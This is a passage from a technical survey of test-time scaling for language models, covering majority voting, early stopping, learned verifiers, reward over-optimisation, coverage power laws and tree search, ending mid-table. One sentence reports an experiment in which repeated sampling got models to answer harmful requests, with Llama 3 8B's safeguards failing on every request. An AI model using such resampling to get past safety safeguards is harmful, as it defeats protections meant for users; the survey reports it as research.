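Majority voting therefore depends heavily on whether wrong answers scatter or coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this using Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought using the same weights. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to a problem coincide from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

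This makes problems look more like the third group, which is bad for voting. But reasoning also makes the model err less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Mixing models can raise the limit on voting accuracy because they make different mistakes. Komiyama and colleagues estimated long-run voting accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, at 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and 73.0% for a weaker Nvidia model. A weighted vote of the two reached 93.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. But the right weights are hard to know in advance. When Komiyama and colleagues chose weights for 165 three-model combinations on the 2024 competition and tested them on the 2025 one, the mixture matched or beat its best member in only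 64% of cases.

### How large the gain is now

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for chains of thought in 2022. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, removing about two-fifths of the errors. Strong models now get most of these problems right on the first try.

Majority voting still produces large gains on hard benchmarks. Iwase and colleagues drew up to 128 samples per problem from reasoning models released in 2025 and measured how many tokens per problem voting needed to reach most of its eventual gain. FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of 100 science questions with free-form answers, and HMMT is a mathematics competition.

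| Model and benchmark | One sample | Plateau | Tokens for 75% of the gain | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% | 45,000 | 107,000 | 2.5 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% | 76.0% | 364,000 | 858,000 | 1.8 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 78.9% | 90.0% | 56,000 | 99,000 | 189,000 |
| Nemotron3-30B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 29.5% | 49.3% | 486,000 | 1.3 million | 6.0 million |
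| Nemotron3-30B, AIME 2025 | 90.2% | 96.7% | 396,000 | 589,000 | 1.2 million |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9.1% | 14.2% | 118,000 | 249,000 | 924,000 |

In the first row, the first 45,000 tokens add about 12 points, and the last 1.5 points take another 2.4 million tokens. Most users should stop well before the plateau. Ministral, the weakest model, gains only 5 points on the science questions, because voting can't help when the model's most common answer is usually wrong.

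Raising the base model's reasoning setting may improve accuracy as much as voting does. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) got 91.8% on AIME 2025 from a single GPT-OSS-120B sample, above the 90.0% at which voting levelled off for Iwase and colleagues, probably because they used a higher reasoning setting. With 512 votes, Fu and colleagues reached 97.0%.

Majority voting has less room to improve accuracy on easier benchmarks. Althoubi found that voting over eight samples on MATH-500 added about 1 point for reasoning models and 3.5 for others. Voting removed a quarter of a single sample's errors for both groups, so reasoning models gained less because they started from a higher score.

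Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, calls voting increasingly wasteful for similar reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Going from three samples to 15 halved the errors but took five times the compute. The smaller Flash-Lite model's accuracy peaked at about 10 samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo blames noise from the extra samples, though a majority vote can also lose accuracy as samples are added, because it becomes less likely to pick the right answer by luck when the model usually gives a wrong one. The evidence is thin because Loo used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so its 0.4-point gain on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA is one question.

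How many samples it takes for voting to level off therefore depends on the benchmark. Three to 15 samples were enough when the model was already nearly always right. On harder sets, Komiyama and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B still improved between 10 and 100 samples, and that about 80 samples usually come fairly close to voting's accuracy limit. Gains on a fixed benchmark also tend to shrink as base models improve.

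### Getting the same accuracy with fewer tokens

Early stopping saves compute on problems where the samples agree. Komiyama and colleagues draw one answer at a time and, after each, calculate how strong the evidence is that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often. They stop sampling when the evidence passes a threshold, so a few identical answers may be enough, but a four-to-three split is not. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of 3 samples to match the accuracy of a fixed 10, and about 10 to match a fixed 100. The token savings were smaller, because the problems where sampling stops early tend to have short answers.

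*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer, and cuts the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 points of full voting's accuracy. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) stops sampling when a written chain of thought and a program give the same answer.

Stopping rules can use more tokens than plain voting if they require too much agreement. Iwase and colleagues tested Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, a 2024 method that stops only when a whole batch of samples agrees. On most of their benchmarks, it needed more tokens than plain voting to reach the same accuracy because occasional wrong answers prevented unanimity. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that compares only the top two answers, did much better. On the AIME problems that Nemotron3-30B mostly solves, it needed about a fifth of the tokens that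 plain voting did.

Confidence weighting gives more weight to samples in which the model assigned high probability to the words it chose. On its own, this improves accuracy very little. Althoubi tried seven versions on eight models and five benchmarks, always with eight samples, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain voting. The weighted and unweighted votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues weighted 512 samples by average confidence, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in the settings they reported.

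DeepConf saves tokens by stopping low-confidence chains of thought early. It first completes 16 chains and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any later chain whose confidence over the last 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold, and it stops sampling when one answer holds 95% of the weighted votes. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 97.9% with 84.7% fewer tokens than voting over 512 complete chains, which scored 97.1%.

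However, the 512-vote baseline uses a lot of compute and is well past the point where accuracy levels off. At equal accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model, the aggressive version saved 63% on average and the cautious one 48%. The aggressive version also lost accuracy in a few settings, such as falling from 92.8% to 92.0% with GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT.

The saving depends on abandoning chains early. Iwase and colleagues tested a version that finishes every chain and then keeps only the most confident 10%. With 250,000 tokens per problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored 35.6% on the science questions this way, compared with 48.2% for plain voting, because the discarded chains had used most of the tokens.

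Iwase and colleagues' own method, prefix consistency, cuts each chain after 75% of its tokens and has the model finish it again. If both endings give the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each answer gets a much smaller vote, an eighth in the strongest version. This works because models repeat correct answers more often than wrong ones. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its correct answers 66% of the time and its wrong ones 22% of the time.

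Prefix consistency can also raise the ceiling, which early stopping can't do. Suppose that a problem has only two possible answers, and that the model repeats a correct one with probability r_C and a wrong one with probability r_W. In the long run, plain voting gets the problem right only if the model is correct more than half the time. Prefix consistency needs a single-sample accuracy of only

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

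which is about 25% at the rates above. In practice the ceiling rose modestly. With 5 million tokens per problem, one version scored 93.0% with GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, against 90.0% for plain voting, a difference of about one problem.

Prefix consistency reaches 99% of the gain from voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and at best 21 times fewer. Near that target, plain voting gains the least accuracy per added token. In the 21-fold case, GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, prefix consistency used only about 1.5 times fewer tokens at 75% of the gain and 2 times fewer at 90%. On AIME with Nemotron3-30B, it used more tokens than plain voting. It also needs a chain of thought that the user can cut and continue, which rules out many closed models.

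| Method | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency, as reported by Loo | Up to 7.9 times fewer samples | Less than 0.1% lower |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | 58% fewer calls | Within 0.4 points |
| Komiyama and colleagues | 3 samples for 10, or 10 for 100 | Same |
| Fu and colleagues | 48% to 63% fewer tokens | Same |
| Iwase and colleagues | Median of 4.6 times fewer tokens | 99% of the gain from voting |

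The table isn't a ranking of the methods, because the models, benchmarks and baselines differ. Early stopping is the easiest to add, since it works with any model whose final answers can be compared.

### Voting and the faithfulness of reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy, using 100 GSM8K problems and 1, 5 or 20 samples. For each chain, Mehta also asked the model to answer without any reasoning. The chain scored 0 if the two answers matched, since the model may not have needed the reasoning, and 1 if they differed.

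| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" when it takes several samples. But the samples are independent, so taking more of them can't make the model think longer. For the same reason, the average faithfulness of 5 or 20 chains should equal that of one, apart from chance. The rise from 0.27 to 0.89 and the fall to 0.66 almost certainly come from how faithfulness was measured. For example, a failed request for the short answer would count as a different answer, and so as faithful reasoning.

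Mehta's accuracy figures also look unreliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78% with one sample, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90% on word problems in Mirzaei's tests. Mehta limited answers to 1,024 tokens and sometimes took the last number in the text as the answer, and either choice could have caused errors. Of the eight accuracy changes, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and it would not be significant after correcting for eight tests.

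The study therefore doesn't show that voting makes reasoning more or less faithful. Voting could still affect which chain a user sees, if the software displays one that supports the winning answer. Mehta did not test this effect by comparing the faithfulness of winning and losing chains on the same problems.

### Where voting cannot be used and how it fails

Majority voting only works when software can recognise that two answers are the same. Two correct proofs rarely match line by line, so each of twenty proofs would get one vote. Voting on the final number in a mathematical argument is possible, but it doesn't test whether the argument is valid. Software can group programs by running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, though it will miss any differences that those inputs don't reveal. For other long answers, a verifier has to choose.

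When voting fails on short answers, many of the model's samples give the same wrong answer. Bahuguna took 64 samples on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. On the worst question, Qwen's chance fell by 47 points. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger on average than the losses. For example, a question that rose from 40% to 100% would outweigh several that fell from 5% to 0%.

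Strong agreement among samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Both models are small and lack reasoning training, and stronger models have fewer questions where the samples agree on a wrong answer. But Althoubi's results suggest that when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

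Anyone with a set of problems and known answers can check for this before running large votes. They can draw about 80 samples per problem, count how often the most frequent answer is correct, and compare that share with single-sample accuracy. The difference is roughly the accuracy gain from voting with many samples. Voting within smaller groups of the same samples shows whether 5 or 10 votes would get most of that gain, and whether accuracy falls beyond that.

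## Best-of-n with a learned verifier

Best-of-n can return a right answer that voting would reject, as long as the verifier gives it the highest score. Some systems instead set a minimum score and return a random answer from those that reach it.

### What verifiers cost and what they catch

An outcome reward model reads a finished solution and returns one number. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a score, then training it on solutions marked right or wrong. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues built an early one, the word-problem verifier whose training compute Davidson and colleagues estimated.

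Scoring solutions takes much less compute than writing them. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Writing 32 solutions to a competition problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scoring them took 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2% as many. The gap in running time on one GPU was wider, with 1,434 seconds for writing and 1.66 for scoring, because the scorer reads a whole solution in one pass while the solver writes one token at a time.

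A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can locate errors and mark down a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Labelled steps for training it are hard to get. Hunter Lightman and colleagues needed 800,000 human judgements to train their 2023 verifier.

A generative verifier is a language model that writes out a check of the solution and ends with a verdict. It can redo a calculation in writing, which a scorer cannot, but the check may be longer than the solution. When Montgomery and colleagues had Heimdall, a verifier of this type, check the same 32 solutions once each, it used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 50% more than it took to write them.

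The verifier can also be a program, which uses almost no GPU time. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but somebody has to state the problem in a formal language such as Lean. Unit tests check the code's output only on chosen inputs, so they miss bugs those inputs don't trigger.

Tests can also reject correct code. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 35 of 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with known correct solutions, some of those solutions failed the tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same code.

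| Verifier | Compute to check a solution, compared with writing it | Wrong answers likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | About 2% | Ones that resemble the right answers in its training data |
| Process reward model | Similar, if it reads each solution once | Ones with errors unlike those people labelled |
| Generative verifier | About 155% per check | Ones with mistakes the checking model would make itself |
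| Unit tests | Almost none | Programs that fail only on untested inputs |
| Proof checker | Almost none | None, if the formal statement is right |

The percentages come from one pair of models and will vary with the size of the verifier and the length of its checks.

### Coverage and selected accuracy

If each sample is right with probability p, then with n samples

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10%, coverage is 65% with 10 samples and above 99.9% with 100. But suppose that the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that the software returns a random answer from those that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often the returned answer is right:

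accuracy = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here a is the probability that a sample is correct and passes, and s is the probability that it passes, whether or not it is correct. In the example, a is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Wrong answers that pass add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so s is 0.18.

| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 43.1% |
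| 20 | 87.8% | 49.1% |
| 100 | Above 99.9% | 50.0% |

With many samples, at least one answer almost always passes, and accuracy settles at a/s, the share of passing answers that are correct. Here that share is 50%, because wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones but one-ninth as likely to pass. More samples don't change it, because they add correct and wrong passing answers in the same proportion.

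Rejecting more wrong answers raises this limit much more than accepting more right ones. If the verifier passed every correct answer, the limit would rise only to 53%. If it passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the limit would be 91%. A better base model also raises the limit, which would be 90% with the original verifier and p = 50%.

With one sample, as in the first row, adding the verifier lowers accuracy because it sometimes rejects the only answer available. The same thing happened with software agents on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real bugs. Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

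Returning the highest-scoring answer changes the limit to the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which may be above or below the share among all that pass. In Iyengar's comparison, a score combined from several weak verifiers reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 competition problems, against about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA science questions, the same score reached only about 43%, while a single judge's verdict reached 46% to 49%. A verifier therefore needs testing on the kind of problem it will be used on.

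Brown and colleagues found a large gap between coverage and accuracy. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. To select an answer, they tried majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

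One possible explanation is that the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could tell from wrong ones. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school problems that ended in the answer marked as correct, and over 90% had sound reasoning. There was something for a better verifier to find. (One problem had a mistake in its official answer, so its "correct" samples were in fact wrong.)

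Coverage translates into accuracy much better when a program can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of bugs in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. But the tests used to identify the working attempts also determine the benchmark score. A developer with a new bug would have to write tests of the same quality to get this gain.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of weaker tests by using the original unit tests of two sets of short programming tasks as the verifier, then regrading the passing programs with far more thorough tests. Passing programs from weak models were wrong more often than those from strong models. For some models, even the passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so these models could not match its accuracy with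 any number of samples.

Iyengar's figures from one of these sets seem to show the opposite. Among wrong programs, the share that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold, because one is a share of passing programs and the other a share of wrong programs. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, 85% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 97%. Anyone who upgrades the base model should still measure the verifier again, because the remaining wrong answers may be harder to catch.

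Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty of up to 8 to each wrong program that passed. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes on a late attempt is more likely to be wrong.

### Why coverage follows a power law

In Brown and colleagues' runs, coverage kept rising up to 10,000 samples, and its curve often followed a power law. Written in the form that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used, the law is

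−log(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where k is the number of samples, and a and b depend on the model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in samples halves that share.

This slow progress is odd because, on any single problem, the chance that all k samples fail shrinks exponentially. It is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. If p were 50% on every problem, ten samples would leave only about 0.1% of them unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual problems and found the expected exponential decline.

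The average declines slowly because of a heavy tail of very hard problems. The model solves nearly all the easy problems within a few dozen samples, leaving those with tiny success rates, and the problems still unsolved after a thousand are harder still. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k samples is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. That is a power law with b = 1. If more of the problems have success rates near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly.

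Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). An experiment on getting models to answer harmful requests supports this. Success over repeated attempts followed the power law for several models, but not for Llama 3 8B, whose safeguards failed on every request within the sampling budget. Its success rose faster than any power law because it had no tail of very hard requests.

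The tail of hard problems also makes average success rates misleading. Iyengar calculated that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in Brown and colleagues' set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would solve 96% of them at least once. Ten samples actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Strong systems have hard tails too. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 bugs were not fixed by any of the 175 submitted systems. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that more training thins the tail up to a limit.

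The distribution of success rates can be used to forecast coverage from a small trial. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues' estimator predicted b with about a tenth of the error of the usual line-fitting, which would need 100 to 10,000 times more samples to be as accurate. The advantage may be smaller in practice. When Iyengar forecast coverage on real problems from 32 samples each, a similar approach was off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

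These late gains in coverage are also the hardest to turn into accuracy. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, coverage with 10,000 samples is above 99.9%. But a verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would return a wrong answer about 99% of the time, because nearly everything that passes is wrong.

### When more samples make the answer worse

With a fixed pass mark, as in the formula above, accuracy levels off as samples are added. If the software instead picks the highest-scoring answer, accuracy can fall, an effect called over-optimisation. This happens because, with more samples, the top-scoring answer is more often one the verifier has overrated.

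Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, ran best-of-n with the imitations, and tracked what the large model thought of the winners. The true score rose and then fell, and its gain over a single sample followed

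gain = d · (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's ordinary answers, and it grows very slowly, from 1.2 with 10 samples to 2.4 with 1,000 and 3.2 with 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the verifier. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 samples, peaks at 1.0 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results at 60,000.

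Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall in quality. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve, the winner tends to have both good quality and a lucky error. Its score therefore overstates its quality, but its true quality still rises on average with every extra sample. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern at the extremes. That could happen if the verifier gives very high scores to a rare type of bad answer that was absent from its training data.

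Larger verifiers and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the verifiers were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of training data with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They recorded each verifier's largest true gain at any number of samples.

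That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest verifier, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. These experiments measured one model's rating of chat answers, not whether the answers were right.

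Montgomery and colleagues found the same weakness in accuracy on mathematics. As they increased the samples from 2 to 128, best-of-n accuracy soon levelled off and sometimes declined. On all three mathematics benchmarks, best-of-n with 32 samples was less accurate than voting. To address this, they combined the verifier's scores with the vote.

| Benchmark | One sample | Best of 32 | Vote of 32 | Vote and scores combined |
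|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 60.8% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.9% | 63.5% | 65.6% |

The combined method groups the samples by final answer, averages the scores in each group, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for smaller groups. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 from its average score, and one that appears 15 times loses 0.11. If scores run from 0 to 1, an answer that appears only once is unlikely to win, even if the verifier overrates it. A simpler version, which adds up the scores for each answer, did about as well.

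Combining voting with a trained scorer gained 0.8 to 2.5 points over voting alone for 2% more compute. The evidence is weaker than the paper's narrow error margins suggest, because 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30, and the margins reflect only which samples were drawn for those 30 problems. But the gain was positive on all four benchmarks and takes little extra compute, so the combination is a sensible default wherever voting works and a trained scorer is available.

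### Generating more samples or checking each more carefully

Every token a generative verifier spends on a check could have gone towards another sample. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at matched budgets. For S solutions with V checks each, they counted the compute as

C = S · (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 checks used 65 times the compute of a solution alone.

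With 32 checks per solution, the verifier let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct match the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when the checks are counted, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting's accuracy had levelled off at around 128 solutions, so more voting could not have produced that gain.

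The pattern was the same for a reasoning model, but the numbers were smaller. When QwQ-32B both solved and checked problems from AIME 2025, checking needed 4 times as much compute as voting to match its accuracy and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5%. Checking helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it almost doubled the small Llama model's score but used 256 times the compute. Check quality also mattered, since a fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt.

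Singhi and colleagues searched for the best split between solutions and checks at each compute budget C, and found that the number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, the best split has about 5 times as many solutions and 3 times as many checks on each.

Montgomery and colleagues compared Heimdall with their low-compute scorer combined with voting, again at equal compute. On AIME 2025, the combination was more accurate up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. Beyond that, new solutions added little, and Heimdall's careful checks made it more accurate. The 15.3% advantage they highlight for the combination was measured with a limit of 13.8 minutes per problem. At 15.7 minutes, the advantage was 2.8%.

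Checking the same answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict from a judge picked at random from eight language models with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, taking the majority raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. Accuracy barely changed, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, taking the majority cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

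According to Iyengar's rule, extra verdicts lower the accuracy limit when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right answers. Testing the rule requires a small set of problems with known answers, several samples per problem and several verdicts per sample.

Stopping early saves compute in best-of-n as it does in voting. If the software returns the first answer that passes, later samples can't change the result. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that stopping at that point saved 5% to 25% of the compute at the same accuracy. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) used a verifier to score two answers and drew more only if the verifier judged both wrong. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this method reached 77% accuracy using three quarters of the tokens that voting needed.

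A strong verifier may be more useful for solving the problem itself than for choosing among candidate answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on questions about videos. Where voting already matched the best accuracy seen for any selection method, adding a verifier did not help and sometimes hurt. In other cases, the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself, and it used less compute because it didn't have to read the candidates. Verification was worthwhile only when voting fell short of that best accuracy and the verifier was both clearly stronger than the base model and from a different model family.

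## Tree search over partial solutions

Tree search has a verifier score partial solutions so the model can abandon bad ones early. On mathematics, it has rarely beaten best-of-n at equal compute, mostly because verifiers score partial solutions inaccurately. It has done better on code, where a program can check the work.

### One beam search, step by step

Beam search is the simplest kind of tree search. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version. The model writes N candidates for the first step, a process reward model scores each one, and the software keeps the best N/M. The model then writes M different next steps for each candidate kept, bringing the total back to N. This repeats until the solutions are complete, and the software returns the one with the highest weighted sum of step scores.

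Take the baker's problem again (7 trays of 12 rolls, 9 dropped, bags of 5), with N = 4 and M = 2.

1. The model writes four first steps: 7 × 12 = 84, 7 × 12 = 74, 12 × 7 = 84 and 7 + 12 = 19. The verifier scores them 0.92, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.05, and the software keeps the two that reach 84.
2. The model continues each survivor twice. Three continuations subtract the dropped rolls and get 75. One forgets them and divides 84 by 5, and the verifier scores it 0.40. The software keeps two of the three that reached 75.
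3. All four continuations divide 75 by 5 and get 15, so the search returns 15.

Both survivors of the first round had the same idea, so from then on the search was exploring only one.

### What Monte Carlo tree search and adaptive branching add

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search can return to partial solutions it left earlier. It estimates the value of a partial solution by completing solutions from it, while beam search ranks partial solutions on the steps generated so far. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes Monte Carlo tree search as four phases that repeat until the budget runs out.

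1. Selection: start at the question and move down the tree, choosing a child at each node, until reaching a partial solution with no children.
2. Expansion: have the model write new next steps from there.
3. Rollout: have the model continue a new step all the way to an answer, and score that answer.
4. Backpropagation: add the score to the running average of every node on the path back to the question.

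The usual selection rule, UCT, picks the child with the highest value of

average score + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the child, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 0.5 and the parent has had 12 visits. A child with 10 visits and an average of 0.6 gets 0.85, while a child with 2 visits and an average of 0.5 gets 1.06. The search therefore tries the less promising child, because it knows so little about it.

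Standard tree searches give every node a fixed number of children. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with adaptive branching. Each node is a complete answer, such as a program, with a score from outside the model, such as the share of public tests the program passes. At each node, the software chooses whether to request a new attempt or refine an existing one.

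In one version, the software keeps a probability distribution for the score of each option. It draws a random number from each distribution and chooses the option with the higher draw, a method called Thompson sampling. Suppose three new attempts passed 20%, 30% and 40% of the tests, and two revisions passed 70% and 80%. With Misaki and colleagues' starting values, the expected scores are 0.35 for a new attempt and 0.67 for another revision. The software still asks for a new attempt about 17% of the time, and that share falls if new attempts keep scoring badly.

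### What a small tree costs

If a solution has 10 steps of 50 tokens, a beam search that keeps 4 partial solutions and writes 4 continuations of each generates 16 candidates per step, or 160 candidates and 8,000 tokens in total. Best-of-16 also generates 8,000 tokens but calls the verifier 16 times instead of 160.

The extra calls take less compute if the verifier keeps the earlier steps in memory. It then reads only the 50 new tokens on each call, or 8,000 in total, compared with 44,000 if it rereads the whole partial solution every time. The table also includes a Monte Carlo tree search that builds the same 160 nodes and runs one rollout from each unfinished one. The table's last column assumes that the verifier is the same size as the base model, so reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one.

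| Method | Tokens generated | Verifier calls | Tokens the verifier reads | Best-of-n with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 | 8,000 | n = 16 |
| Beam search, earlier steps in memory | 8,000 | 160 | 8,000 | n = 16 |
| Beam search, rereading | 8,000 | 160 | 44,000 | n = 52 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, earlier steps in memory | 44,000 | 160 | 44,000 | n = 88 |

A generative verifier widens the gap. If each check takes 200 written tokens, beam search adds 32,000 tokens and best-of-16 adds 3,200.

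### REBASE, an early success

Early tree searches often used far more compute than sampling. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, designed a cheaper one called REBASE, short for reward balanced search. It has no rollouts and doesn't drop everything below a cut-off. Instead, it shares out a fixed number of continuations among the partial solutions according to their scores:

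continuations for node j = round( B · e^(Rⱼ/T) / Σₖ e^(Rₖ/T) )

B is the number of continuations available, Rⱼ is the verifier's score for node j, and T controls how strongly the split favours high scores. With B = 8, T = 0.2 and scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the four nodes get 5, 2, 1 and 0 continuations. When a solution finishes, B falls by one, so the search ends with as many solutions as it started with. A vote weighted by the verifier's scores then picks the answer.

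| Base model | Method | Operations per problem | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
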